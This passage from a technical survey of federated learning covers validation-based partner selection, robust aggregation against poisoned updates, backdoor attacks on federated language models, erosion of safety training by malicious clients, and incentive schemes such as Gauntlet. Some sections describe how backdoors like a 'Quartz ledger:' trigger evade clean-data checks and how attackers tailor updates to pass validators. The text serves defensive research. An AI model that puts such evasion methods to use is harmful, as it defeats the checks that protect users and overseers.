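In this invented example, client i's earlier model has a held-out loss of 2.0. Peer C's model has a much higher loss on client i's data, perhaps because C has unrelated text or wrong labels.

| | Peer A | Peer B | Peer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on client i's held-out data | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Distance from client i's model | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Drop in loss divided by distance | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.25 |
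| FedFomo weight | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Softmax of the negative losses | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Weight proportional to 1/loss | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.22 |

FedFomo gives B more weight than A, although A has the lower loss, because B achieves nearly the same improvement with half the change. It excludes C. The softmax gives C a weight of only 0.11, but C's model is the farthest away. If the client averages models, C moves the client's model by 0.11 × 4 = 0.44, slightly more than B does (0.42 × 1 = 0.42).

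The last row follows *Test-time collective prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Guo and colleagues, 2021), which weights each model by the inverse of its squared error on the judging party's own data. The method combines the predictions of finished models, not their parameters. The parties repeatedly average one another's predictions until they agree, and the method avoids zero weights because positive weights guarantee a single consensus. Giving a poor model some weight can also improve the average if its errors are unbiased and independent of the others' errors, but a client with mislabelled data or text in another language is unlikely to meet that condition.

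### FedFomo's results

Zhang and colleagues tested FedFomo on image classification. For the main experiments, they sorted CIFAR-10 images into groups that looked alike to a trained network, and gave each of 15 clients images from one group. In a further test with five groups, they shuffled the held-out and test sets among the clients, so that a client might train on one kind of image and need to classify another. These are the accuracies in percent:

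| | 2 groups | 5 groups | 10 groups | 5 groups, shuffled targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 60.03 | 76.52 | 92.64 | 20.39 |
| FedAvg | 38.92 | 32.13 | 10.10 | 23.11 |
| Best of the other methods | 83.79 | 78.66 | 94.57 | 43.70 |
| FedFomo, 10 downloads per round | 79.59 | 85.53 | 95.55 | 63.98 |

The last column shows the main advantage of the validation signal. Clients that trained alone learned from the wrong kind of image, while FedFomo matched clients with partners that had the right kind and beat the next best method by 20 points.

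The benefit of FedFomo depends on having suitable partners. In another experiment, each client held only two of the ten image classes. With 15 clients, few shared classes, and FedFomo reached 92.73% accuracy, the same as training alone. With 100 clients, it reached 92.67%, compared with 85.42% for training alone.

### Inferring collaborators by expectation-maximisation

Sui, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Find Your Friends*, treat the choice of partners as a question of statistical inference. Their method, FedeRiCo, assumes that client i's data came from one of the clients' distributions, without saying which. Expectation-maximisation, a standard method for problems with a hidden variable, alternates between two steps:

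1. In the expectation step, client i calculates how probable it is that client j's model describes its data: w_ij ∝ π_ij exp(−Σ_s ℓ_s(θ_j)). Here π_ij is the probability from the previous round and ℓ_s(θ_j) is the loss of client j's model on client i's example s.
2. In the maximisation step, client i keeps w_ij as its new starting probability. It also computes the gradient of model j's loss on its own data, multiplies it by w_ij and sends it to client j, which uses it to update the model.

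The clients that use a model therefore train it, and a model that no client uses stops changing. To make a prediction, client i runs every model it gives noticeable weight and averages their outputs.

The exponential resembles the softmax of Wagner and colleagues but uses the sum of the losses instead of the mean. If two models differ by 0.05 in average loss over 200 examples, their sums differ by 10, and the better model gets about 22,000 times the weight of the other, compared with 1.05 times if the mean were used. FedeRiCo's weights are never exactly zero, but in practice most of them are negligible.

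Multiplying by the previous round's probability makes the weights even more extreme, because the losses add up over the rounds and a partner with a small early lead soon gets all the weight. Sui and colleagues therefore use a moving average that combines 60% of the newest loss with 40% of the old average. In their tests, this spread the weight over several similar clients.

They compared FedeRiCo with FedFomo on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, with eight to ten clients. These are the accuracies with four groups of clients that held different classes:

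| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 69.03 | 31.05 | 88.05 |
| FedAvg | 13.93 | 18.36 | 51.25 |
| FedAvg, then local fine-tuning | 45.65 | 36.17 | 84.50 |
| FedFomo | 71.05 | 24.53 | 87.86 |
| FedeRiCo | 78.22 | 41.41 | 93.76 |

FedeRiCo was the only method that beat local training in all nine settings tested. Part of its lead may come from averaging the outputs of several models, which often improves accuracy even when the models are equally good. With a language model, each extra partner would add another pass through the network for every token.

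FedFomo did worse than training alone on CIFAR-100, whereas in its own paper it did much better (with four groups, 39.94% compared with 28.44%). Having less data probably explains part of the reversal. Clients in the FedFomo paper had about 3,300 images each. Here they had about 750 for training, and FedFomo held out a fifth of those, so each client judged models on about 150 images covering some 25 classes.

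FedeRiCo computes the losses on each client's training data, without a held-out set. This leaves all the examples available for training but favours the client's own model. If that model has memorised the data, its loss will be very low even if a partner's model would do better on new data.

### Choosing the peers with the lowest loss

A client can also rank models by loss and ignore how large the losses are. *Decentralized federated learning of deep neural networks on non-iid data* (Onoszko, Karlsson et al., 2021) introduces PENS, a method that does this in a gossip network, where clients send their models to randomly chosen peers without a server. In the first stage, each client waits until it has received ten models, computes their losses on its own training data, and averages the two models with the lowest losses. After 200 rounds, it identifies the peers whose models it has selected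 more often than chance would predict. In the second stage, it exchanges models only with those peers.

A client makes 400 choices among 99 peers, so it would select each peer about four times if it chose at random. If only half the peers have suitable data and the client always chooses correctly, it selects each suitable peer about eight times. One lucky result is therefore not enough to make a peer a permanent partner.

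In one experiment, 100 clients each had 400 CIFAR-10 images, and half of the clients had their images turned upside down. An oracle with access to the clients' orientations reached 58.1% accuracy, and PENS reached 57.8%. Random gossip reached 54.7% and training alone only 33.4%, so most of the benefit came from collaborating at all rather than from choosing partners well. Of the partners that PENS selected, 99.7% had the same orientation as the client, although it missed about 30% of the suitable ones. With 100 images per client, 95.8% of the selected partners still had the same orientation.

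The first stage always averages the best two of ten models, even if all ten are harmful. With four orientations instead of two, about a quarter of random samples would contain fewer than two suitable peers. PENS still matched the oracle in that experiment (53.4% and 53.2%), which suggests that the second stage made up for these early mistakes.

### Learning the mixing weights

All of these rules score one model at a time, but the client will use a combination of models. The client could instead treat the trust weights as parameters and adjust them by gradient descent on the held-out loss. If the combined model is Σ_j w_j θ_j, the derivative of the loss with respect to w_j is the inner product of θ_j and the loss gradient at the combined model. In the one-parameter example, the client would then give its partner a weight of 0.4, which brings both x and the loss to zero.

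In *Learning to Collaborate in Decentralized Learning of Personalized Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2022) learn mixing weights for image tasks. According to Wagner and colleagues, this method minimises each client's validation loss directly and derives the weights from inner products between encoded versions of the clients' models. It risks overfitting when there are many partners and few held-out examples, because some combination will fit those examples by luck.

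*Decentralized Personalized Federated Learning* (2024), which Kharrat, Canini and Horváth published in 2025 as *DPFL*, instead has each client search for the set of partners that minimises its validation loss, up to a maximum number of partners. With 19 candidates and a limit of three, there are 1,160 possible sets, so the method uses a greedy algorithm. Adding the best remaining partner one at a time would take at most 54 evaluations.

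CoMiGS, Fan and colleagues' method for combining a shared adapter with a private one, uses held-out data to choose between adapters instead of clients. At each feed-forward layer, a small router turns the current token's representation x into two weights, p = softmax(φx), and the layer adds the adapters' outputs in those proportions. Each client alternates between training the router φ on held-out text with the adapters fixed and training the adapters on the training text with the router fixed. A server averages the clients' shared adapters.

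CoMiGS trains the router on separate text because the router has few parameters and overfits easily, and because the held-out text can represent what the client needs even if the client's training text does not. The experiments compare CoMiGS with pFedMoE, an earlier method that trains the router and adapters together on the training text, and with versions with both adapters private or both shared. The table shows test perplexities for GPT-2 in the first three columns and Llama 3.2 in the last.

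| | Four languages | SlimPajama | News with mixed test data | Common Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pFedMoE | 52.27 | 25.40 | 38.72 | 20.41 |
| CoMiGS, one shared and one private | 47.19 | 21.79 | 33.53 | 18.37 |
| CoMiGS, two private | 46.36 | 22.51 | 35.81 | 18.46 |
| CoMiGS, two shared | 58.31 | 21.36 | 31.18 | 20.18 |

CoMiGS beat pFedMoE by 2 to 5 points. The held-out text may not explain the whole margin, since Fan and colleagues report that a router trained on fresh batches of training text remained competitive when the test data resembled the training data.

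The version with two private adapters exchanges nothing with other clients, yet it did best on the four languages and almost as well as the mixed version on Common Corpus. There the gain over training alone came mostly from the router rather than from collaboration. On the news data, where every client needed all four categories, sharing both adapters worked best. The mixed version was never far behind the better of the other two, which is useful to a client that can't tell in advance how much it has in common with the others.

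CoMiGS also avoids having to test other clients' models. The researchers estimate that it needs 1.25% more computation than FedAvg but half as much communication, since clients send only the shared adapter.

### The cost of testing every model

If every client tests every model, N clients perform N² evaluations per round. This is manageable for nine clients. In the experiments of Wagner and colleagues, each client trained on about 2.6 million tokens between exchanges. If each held out 160,000 tokens for validation, as many as in its test set, scoring nine models would mean evaluating 1.4 million tokens. Training on a token takes two to three times as much computation as evaluating it, so scoring would add roughly a quarter to the computation. With 100 clients, each would have to evaluate 16 million tokens, which takes two to three times as much computation as the training.

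The usual remedy is for each client to test only a few peers per round. If each of 100 clients tests three, the total falls from 10,000 evaluations to 300. An early example is *Fully Decentralized Joint Learning of Personalized Models and Collaboration Graphs* (2019), in which a user picks a few other users at random, requests their current models and losses, and uses these to update its collaboration weights.

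Random sampling alone wastes most tests on unsuitable peers, so FedFomo and FedeRiCo also use results from earlier rounds. A FedFomo client keeps a running total of the weights, including negative ones, that it has calculated for each peer, and usually downloads the models with the highest totals. With some probability, it downloads a random one instead. In the experiments, downloading more models per round raised accuracy, but changing the amount of random exploration had no consistent effect.

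FedeRiCo clients test three peers per round and explore at random 30% of the time. For peers they have not tested recently, they reuse the last known loss. A client that explores too little can miss good partners. Training was slow when clients sampled peers only at random, because most of the gradients they exchanged had weights close to zero. Even one peer per round gave a clear improvement over training alone.

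These tests involved only eight to ten clients, and exploration takes longer in a larger group. A client that tests three new peers in every round needs 33 rounds to test 99 peers once, and by then the first results are out of date. This matters most for a client with rare data, because it may have only one suitable partner.

### Noise from small held-out sets

A loss measured on m examples is an estimate. When a client compares two models on the same examples, the standard error of the difference is s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the difference from one example to the next. If s is 1 and one model is truly better by 0.1, the standard error with 100 examples is also 0.1, as large as the true difference.

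| Held-out examples | Standard error | Chance that the worse model looks better |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 31% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 16% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 2% |
| 1,600 | 0.025 | 0.003% |

Halving the error takes four times as many examples, and clients that need collaborators usually have few to spare.

FedFomo replaces negative weights with zero, which turns this noise into a bias. A peer that offers no improvement appears helpful half the time and gets zero weight the other half, so its average weight is positive. With 25 validation examples, its apparent improvement averages 0.08 once negative values are set to zero, compared with 0.14 for a peer whose true improvement is 0.1. If their models are equally far away, the useless peer therefore gets more than half as much weight as the useful one on average. With 400 examples, the averages are 0.02 and 0.10.

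Small held-out sets matter less when clients differ widely. If the true gap between two models is 1.0 instead of 0.1, even 25 examples are enough to rank them almost without error. This may explain why small held-out sets did little harm in FedFomo's own tests, where each client had about 3,300 images and the groups were quite distinct. The researchers varied the held-out share from 1% to 90%, and accuracy dropped noticeably only when clients held out more than half their images and had too few left for training. By contrast, when loss-based partner selection lost to cosine similarity in the 2026 comparison, the researchers attributed the result to noise from clients with few examples.

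For language models, the number of tokens overstates the precision of a validation result, because tokens from the same article tend to be easy or hard together. If a validation set has 20 articles of 500 tokens each, and the loss differences of any two tokens in an article have a correlation of only 0.01, the 10,000 tokens are worth about 1,700 independent ones. The standard error is then 2.4 times what it would be if all the tokens were independent. A client with limited space for held-out text would learn more from short passages of many articles than from long passages of a few.

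Averaging over rounds, as FedeRiCo does, smooths out changes in the models but does not remove this error, because the client tests them on the same examples each time. If those examples suit a particular peer in one round, they will probably suit it in later rounds too. A client could hold out different examples in each round, but its own model would already have trained on most of them and would look better than it is.

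## Validation checks against low-quality and poisoned updates

A server or client can also filter updates with held-out data, by measuring how each update changes the loss and discarding those that increase it. Unlike Krum and similar rules, this check does not require honest updates to resemble one another or honest clients to be in the majority. Like FLTrust, it requires clean, trusted data.

### Ranking updates by the loss they remove

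Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, turned this idea into a ranking. The server has the current parameters x and receives a gradient u from each client. It computes

Score(u) = f(x) − f(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²,

where f is the average loss on a few of the server's own examples, γ is the learning rate and ρ sets the strength of a size penalty. The first two terms give the drop in loss if the server applied this gradient alone. The penalty favours small gradients, because a small faulty one does less harm and the honest ones can cancel it more easily. The server discards the b lowest-scoring gradients and averages the rest, where b must be at least the number of faulty clients. It draws its examples only after all the gradients have arrived, so attackers cannot tailor their gradients to them.

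In this invented example, the shared model has a loss of 2.00 on the server's data and ρ is 0.01.

| Client | Length of u | Loss afterwards | Drop in loss | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | 1.90 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Honest, unusual data | 2 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Free rider | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong labels | 2 | 2.08 | −0.08 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| Reversed gradient | 2 | 2.11 | −0.11 | 0.04 | −0.15 |

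Three of the five clients contribute nothing useful, so the server sets b to 3 and keeps two gradients, the first honest client's and the free rider's empty one. It drops the honest client with unusual data. That client's gradient would have lowered the loss slightly, but the size penalty outweighs the gain.

If at most b clients are faulty, every gradient the server keeps scores at least as well as at least one gradient from an honest client. Zeno can therefore tolerate a faulty majority, and in principle one honest client is enough. The guarantee applies only to the loss on the server's data.

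Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, using four images to compute each score. The faulty clients either trained on flipped labels, with each label k replaced by 9 − k, or all sent the same reversed gradient. With 8 faulty clients, Zeno did about as well as Krum against flipped labels. With 12, it did much better than Krum, the median and plain averaging, and it was the only rule that did not diverge under reversed gradients. Krum's guarantee covers at most 8 faulty clients out of 20, so it did not apply to the tests with 12. Even plain averaging worked with 8 reversed gradients, because they were of normal length and the honest ones outweighed them.

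Four images seem very few, because small held-out sets are noisy. Xie and colleagues argue that even one example is enough, because the noise in the loss does not appear in their convergence bound. But their proof treats the selected gradients as independent of the examples used to select them, although a harmful gradient that happens to suit those examples is more likely to be selected. In the experiments, larger batches helped only slightly, perhaps because the server draws new examples each round and the errors partly average out.

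The server also had access to the entire dataset, even in a test where each client trained on a different part of it. Federated servers usually lack this access. If a server has no Catalan examples, it may well rank a Catalan client's gradient below a free rider's.

### Removing updates that raise error or loss

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) combines validation with an existing aggregation rule. For each client, the server computes one global model with that client's contribution and another without it, and compares them on held-out examples. It then removes the c clients whose inclusion raises the error rate or the loss the most and aggregates the others, where c is the assumed number of attackers.

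The researchers tested this with 100 clients, 20 of them compromised, on the classification of handwritten digits. The server had 100 validation images. The attackers did not send random noise but calculated updates that would push a particular aggregation rule in the wrong direction. These are the test error rates in percent:

| Aggregation rule and attack | No attack | Attack, no check | Error check | Loss check | Both checks |
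|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, attack on Krum | 14 | 72 | 62 | 58 | 48 |
| Trimmed mean, attack on trimmed mean | 12 | 23 | 21 | 12 | 12 |
| Median, attack on trimmed mean | 13 | 19 | 25 | 13 | 14 |
| Median, attack on Krum | 13 | 17 | 21 | 20 | 19 |

Loss was the better measure overall. With 100 images, the error rate can change only in steps of one percentage point, and one client among 100 will often not change it. The loss also reflects small changes in the model's confidence.

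The loss check completely stopped the attack on the trimmed mean but left Krum with an error rate of 58%, probably because the attackers' models were close together. Krum picks a single model, so if the server leaves out the compromised model that Krum would have picked, Krum can pick another that is nearly the same. The loss then barely changes, so no single attacker appears to be responsible. Testing each model by itself, as Zeno does, would avoid this problem.

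In the last row, all the checks made the results worse. Fang and colleagues attribute such cases to the checks removing honest clients. They also warn that the checks slow learning from new kinds of data, because a server may wrongly classify an update based on such data as an attack.

Resistance to label flipping was weak evidence of security. In a neural network test without any validation check, flipped labels changed the error rate by at most one percentage point under Krum, the trimmed mean and the median. The calculated updates raised the error rate from 10% to 69% under Krum, even though the server kept the best model from the entire run.

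### Letting clients vote on the new model

A server may have little validation data, while its clients together have a great deal. In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), the clients therefore check each new global model:

1. The server averages the updates and sends the resulting model to ten randomly chosen clients, together with the most recent models that passed the check.
2. Each client computes how the error rate for every class changed from one model to the next on its own data.
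3. It compares the latest change with the earlier ones. If the latest change is unusually far from its neighbours, the client votes to reject the model.
4. If at least q clients vote to reject, the server goes back to the previous model.

The server never inspects individual updates, so the method works with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates. However, this means the server cannot identify the attacker, so when it detects an attack it must discard the whole round, including the honest clients' updates. If 10 of 100 clients were attackers and each round used 10 clients chosen at random, about two thirds of the rounds would include at least one attacker, so the attackers could stop most of the training even if detection were perfect.

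BaFFLe was designed to detect backdoors. On CIFAR-10, a single client tried to make the model classify cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds, and none of the voting clients had such pictures. With 20 earlier rounds for comparison and a quorum of five, the clients detected every attack and rejected 2% to 3% of clean models. A server checking alone with a small dataset also detected every attack but rejected 11% to 19% of clean models.

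Andreina and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the method and adjusted the update until the model correctly classified the attacker's own clean images. The attacker could not check for side effects on anyone else's data. The voting clients missed 11% of these attacks under one of three ways of dividing the data and none under the other two. The server alone missed a third of them under two of the three.

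Voting introduces a new weakness, because malicious clients can vote too. Since some honest clients also misjudge models, the researchers estimate that the scheme tolerates only about three malicious voters out of ten. Detection also depends on the history used for comparison. On handwritten characters, clients with only 10 earlier rounds to compare against missed every attack, even though the attack made the model misclassify an entire class.

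BaFFLe would need some changes to work with language models. With LoRA, sending 21 earlier models would take only about 50 MB for the GPT-2 adapters described earlier. But free text has no fixed classes, so clients would have to track the loss by topic or type of task. The attack used to test BaFFLe also replaced much of the global model in a single round, which makes side effects easier to see. The attacks of Fang and colleagues continued in every round, and the training error kept falling until training converged, so a round-by-round comparison would have had no sudden jump to detect.

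### Why clean data does not reveal a backdoor

BaFFLe detected backdoors because they worsened the model's performance on ordinary images. If an attacker avoids this and the held-out data contains no trigger, the backdoor cannot affect the validation loss, however many clean examples the validator uses.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small language model learns to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The attacker adds training examples that begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and in which the model agrees with the user. After training, the model follows the wrong suggestion in nearly 100% of prompts that contain the phrase, while its accuracy without the phrase stays at about 88%, the same as before the attack. This was ordinary fine-tuning by one party, but a validator in a federated system who didn't know the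 phrase would likewise measure only the unchanged accuracy.

Federated tests also show that a backdoored model can perform well on clean data. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, tested a small language model trained on Reddit posts and a sentiment classifier based on ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. Attack success stayed above 95% during 200 rounds of attack and for another 200 rounds afterwards. The classifier's clean accuracy fell by more than 3% when the attack began, then gradually recovered while the backdoor remained. A validator would have had its best chance of noticing the attack during the initial drop, since a check introduced later would have compared one backdoored model with another.

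The server itself may be the attacker. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) studies this case for question-answering models and reports that the poisoned model answered clean questions about as well as an unpoisoned FedAvg model. Clients that test the global model on their own questions would therefore have little reason to reject it.

A validation set might contain the trigger by chance, but probably too rarely to matter. If one of 1,000 held-out examples contains it and the loss on that example rises by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.005. This is well below the standard error, which is about 0.03 for a standard deviation of 1, by the same calculation as for comparing two models.

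Poisoned validation data can make the check favour backdoored models. *ProtegoFed* (2026) considers clients whose instruction data contains scattered poisoned examples, in proportions that vary by client, and warns that one client's own data may not be enough for an effective defence. If a client holds out part of such data for validation, the validation set contains triggers paired with the attacker's answers. A backdoored model predicts those answers better than a clean one, so it gets a lower loss and possibly a higher trust weight.

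*FedGraph* (2026) notes that a malicious client can choose the trigger, the share of poisoned examples and which updates to upload. The client can therefore test an update on clean data before sending it. The paper also describes backdoors in federated fine-tuning of language models as still underexplored.

### Lost safety training

Ordinary conversations are also a poor test of whether a model still refuses harmful requests. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 under FedAvg. Honest clients trained on real conversations from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, and malicious clients trained on unsafe answers from BeaverTails. The paper measured safety on harmful requests with two scores, one from a pattern-matching rule and one from a judge model. It measured general usefulness by the first-turn score on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose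 answers another model grades.

| Honest data | Malicious clients | Safe by rule (%) | Safe by judge (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | None | 90.77 | 75.77 | 2.72 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 20% | 60.77 | 20.77 | 3.18 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 50% | 45.77 | 7.69 | 3.34 |
| WildChat | None | 84.81 | 53.85 | 4.17 |
| WildChat | 20% | 52.50 | 10.58 | 3.78 |
| WildChat | 50% | 37.88 | 5.00 | 3.88 |

With LMSYS-Chat, the model's MT-Bench score rose as more malicious clients joined, so a server that relied on that score would have accepted their updates. With WildChat, the score fell by only about a tenth. MT-Bench grades whole answers, and held-out loss may behave somewhat differently. But a small rise in loss could equally come from an honest client with unrelated data, so it would be weak evidence of an attack on safety.

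A useful validation set needs harmful requests. The judge can let the model answer them and have a classifier rate the answers, or compute the loss on prepared refusals. The second method takes less compute, but the loss also rises for a model that has only learned to phrase its refusals differently. The result of the first method also depends on the classifier. With 20% malicious clients and LMSYS-Chat, the rule-based classifier passed 61% of the answers and the judge model only 21%.

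Instead of handwritten tests, the server could use the examples that Ye and colleagues generate for their extra safety training, as long as it kept them out of training. They include ordinary questions with helpful answers, which a validation set also needs because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. This test would still miss a model that complies with harmful requests only after a secret trigger.

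Tao and colleagues used labelled data differently. Before federated training begins, the server trains a simple linear classifier on examples of benign and malicious updates, using only the changes to the B factors in the model's first layer. It then gives less weight to clients whose updates the classifier flags. With LMSYS-Chat and 30% malicious clients, the best version raised the judge's safety score from 14.81% to 77.12%, while the best of seven older defences reached 20.58%. This qualifies the claim by Ye and colleagues that malicious and honest updates are indistinguishable, since a classifier trained on labelled examples may easily separate updates that are hard to separate by distance. However, the server must have examples of the attack in advance, and a different kind of attack might not look the same.

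### Free riders and the change in loss

A model's validation score does not show whether the client improved it. In the earlier example, the free rider returns the shared model, which has a loss of 2.00, and the two honest clients return models with losses of 1.90 and 1.98. If a judge applies the softmax of Wagner and colleagues to these losses, the honest clients get weights of 0.35 and 0.33 and the free rider gets 0.32. The weights are nearly equal because all three clients started from the same good model.

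The judge should instead measure how much each update lowers the shared model's loss, as Zeno does. The free rider's update leaves the loss unchanged. If the weights were proportional to these reductions, the two honest clients would get 0.83 and 0.17, and the free rider would get 0.

The change in loss still does not prove that a client did any work. A free rider that copies the first honest client's update also lowers the loss by 0.10 and gets the same credit. Leaving out one client at a time, as Fang and colleagues do, can instead give the honest client too little credit. When the server removes one copy of the update, the other remains, so both clients may appear to contribute little.

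### Gauntlet and open participation

Copying becomes a serious problem when strangers can join and earn money for their contributions. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a system the company Templar AI built for this situation. Participants, called peers, need no approval, and the Bittensor blockchain pays them in tokens according to their scores. In both Gauntlet runs described here, peers pretrain a language model from scratch on public web text rather than fine-tune one on private data.

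Each peer sends a compressed pseudo-gradient Δ, which points in the opposite direction to an update, so the model subtracts it. A validator then scores the peers as follows:

1. It runs quick checks on many peers. A pseudo-gradient must arrive within a short time window and have the right format. Each peer also sends two parameter values from every tensor, which the validator compares with its own copy to see whether the peer's model has fallen more than about three steps behind.
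2. It selects a few peers at random and computes LossScore = L(θ; D) − L(θ − βΔ; D), where D is a random sample of training data. The step size β is smaller than the learning rate, because large steps gave inconsistent rankings.
3. It ranks these peers by LossScore and updates a running rating for each, in the way that players of a game gain or lose rating points.
4. It repeats the loss test on data that it had assigned to that particular peer. A peer that trained on this data should improve the loss there more than on random data. A running average μ records how often this happens, counting +1 for yes and −1 for no.
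5. It multiplies μ by the rating to get the peer's final score. Every failed quick check reduces μ by a quarter.
6. It gives the 15 highest-scoring peers equal weights in the next step of training and all others a weight of zero.

The fourth step deals with copying. A copied pseudo-gradient is computed from another peer's assigned data, so it should do no better on the copier's assigned data than on random data. Its μ and final score then stay near zero. But μ reflects only the direction of the difference, not its size, so a peer could in principle pass this check by training a little on its own assigned data and adding a copied pseudo-gradient.

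Payments depend on the square of the score, measured from the lowest score in the group, to discourage one person from registering as many peers. If scores grew in proportion to computing power, a person running one peer with a score of 10 would earn 100 units, but splitting the same computing power between two peers with scores of 5 would earn only 50 in total.

The rating in the third step compensates for noise in LossScore. In a simulation with three peers, one was ordinary, one processed twice as much data, and one was three rounds behind. LossScore varied greatly from round to round, but the rating soon separated the three. The simulation did not test deliberate poisoning.

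The first live run trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model for 20,000 rounds. It scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, the same as a model trained conventionally for the same number of steps, and came within half a point of that model on two other tests. Its loss fell faster than the conventional model's in the first half of the run, which Lidin and colleagues take as a sign that the payments encouraged peers to process more data or tune their training. They could not measure how much data each peer used. They estimate the total at 100 to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the conventional model, so the comparison does not show that the peers trained more efficiently.

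The validator could run the loss test on only five peers per round. With 15 or more peers, it tested each one at most once every three rounds on average, so a trusted peer that turned malicious could influence several steps before its next test. The researchers acknowledge this risk, especially from a single very large pseudo-gradient. They therefore scale all contributions to the same length before combining them, and report that this greatly reduced the effect of faulty peers.

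### The 72-billion-parameter run

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later run that used Gauntlet for a much larger model. It reports that at least 70 different peers contributed to training on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The run compressed pseudo-gradients with SparseLoCo, a method from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). Each peer was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which kept casual participants out.

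On average, 24.4 peers submitted pseudo-gradients in each round and the validator selected 16.9 of them, with a maximum of 20. The system deliberately attracts extra peers to replace those who leave, so the 31% left out were not all faulty or dishonest. The researchers say the validator filtered out submissions that seemed poor or copied, but the averages do not show how many.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained in data centres on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag it scored lower, at 80.6% compared with 84.3%. These results show that training with open participation and loss-based selection can work at this scale, but they cannot isolate the effect of Gauntlet because the data and training methods also differed. They are also not evidence of resistance to backdoors, because the loss on web text would not reveal a trigger.

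Two conditions that helped Gauntlet would be missing in federated fine-tuning. Each peer was assigned public text, so the validator could test whether the peer had trained on it. A validator cannot run this test on a hospital's private records. All peers also trained on similar data, which made a common loss test fair. In a fine-tuning group, the same test would penalise an honest client with an unusual language or task.

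Gauntlet also depends on all peers holding the same model. In an earlier version, peers' models could drift apart, and the developers found it hard to tell whether a poor score came from the contribution or from the drift. Clients that each build a personal model would face this problem constantly, and each would need to test updates on its own model. The team fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on 14.8 billion tokens, but did so offline after the collaborative run, so the fine-tuning did not test Gauntlet.

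### Scoring examples before training

When the server checks updates, it must accept or reject each one as a whole, even if the client trained on 700 good examples and 300 bad ones. For honest clients, it may be better to remove the bad examples before training.

*Data Quality Control in Federated Instruction-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes instruction-response alignment, a score for finding answers that do not fit their instructions. The score takes little computation, and each client calculates it on its own data, which keeps the text private. One general way to measure such a fit is to compare the model's loss on an answer with and without the instruction. If the instruction makes the answer no easier to predict, the two may not belong together.

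Clients also need a common standard for data quality, since the best half of a poor dataset may still be poor. *Enhancing Data Quality in Federated Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2024) sets one threshold for all clients by scoring a reference set, called anchor data. In tests with 20 clients, models trained on the selected examples consistently beat those trained on the unfiltered low-quality data, whether or not the clients had similar data. With two of the scoring methods, the global model could outperform one trained on an "oracle" set of good data.

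A client whose data contains accidental errors has good reason to apply such a filter, because doing so improves its own model. A poisoner can skip the filter or report false scores. Even an honest client may keep poisoned examples, since a fluent answer to a harmful request can fit the instruction perfectly.

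## Prediction agreement on shared data

Prediction agreement does not require correct answers for the reference data, and if clients exchange only predictions, their models can have different architectures. But without correct answers, a client can measure only how closely other clients' predictions resemble its own, not whether they are correct.

### Consensus by repeated averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot published a model in 1974 of how a panel of experts might reach agreement. Each expert i starts with an estimate p_i and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of everyone's current estimates:

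p_i ← Σ_j w_ij p_j.

Here w_ij is the trust weight that expert i gives to expert j. Suppose expert A starts with an estimate of 10 and gives weights of 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B, while expert B starts with 16 and gives 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B. Their estimates are 11.2 and 13.6 after one round, 11.7 and 12.6 after two, and eventually converge to 12, which is two thirds of A's first estimate plus one third of B's. A has more influence because B gives A more trust than A gives B.

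The outcome depends on everyone following the rule. If B kept repeating 16, A's estimate would rise to 15.4 after ten rounds and eventually to 16. With fixed weights, a single participant who never changes their answer can therefore decide the result, as long as the others place some trust in them.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used DeGroot's model for the inverse-error weighting described earlier. For each new input, each party measures the models' errors on only the most similar of its own labelled examples, so a model's weight can vary from input to input. With enough data, the consensus weights approach the inverse of each model's expected squared error at that input. This is the best possible weighting if the models' errors are uncorrelated and average to zero.

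In a simulation where five parties each fitted a straight line to a different part of a curve, the method reduced the squared error more than 50-fold compared with equal averaging. The benefit was smaller on real data, where equal averaging had a higher error in all 15 combinations of dataset and model type, by 0.1% to 96%.

Another suggestion is to remove one party at a time and recalculate the consensus, which shows how much the result depends on each party. Like the leave-one-out checks described earlier, this can miss two attackers that send the same predictions.

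### Labelling the reference data together

The trust weights in that method come from labelled data, so they are a form of the validation signal. Fan, Mendler-Dünner and Jaggi (2023), in *Collaborative Learning via Prediction Consensus*, replaced the labels with agreement and used the resulting consensus to train the models. Each round of their method has five steps:

1. Client i runs its model on every reference example x and sends the resulting class probabilities, f_i(x), to all other clients.
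2. It scores each client j by γ_ij = (1/n) Σ_x β_i(x) cos(f_i(x), f_j(x)), where n is the number of reference examples.
3. It divides each score by the sum of all its scores to get the trust weights: w_ij = γ_ij / Σ_k γ_ik.
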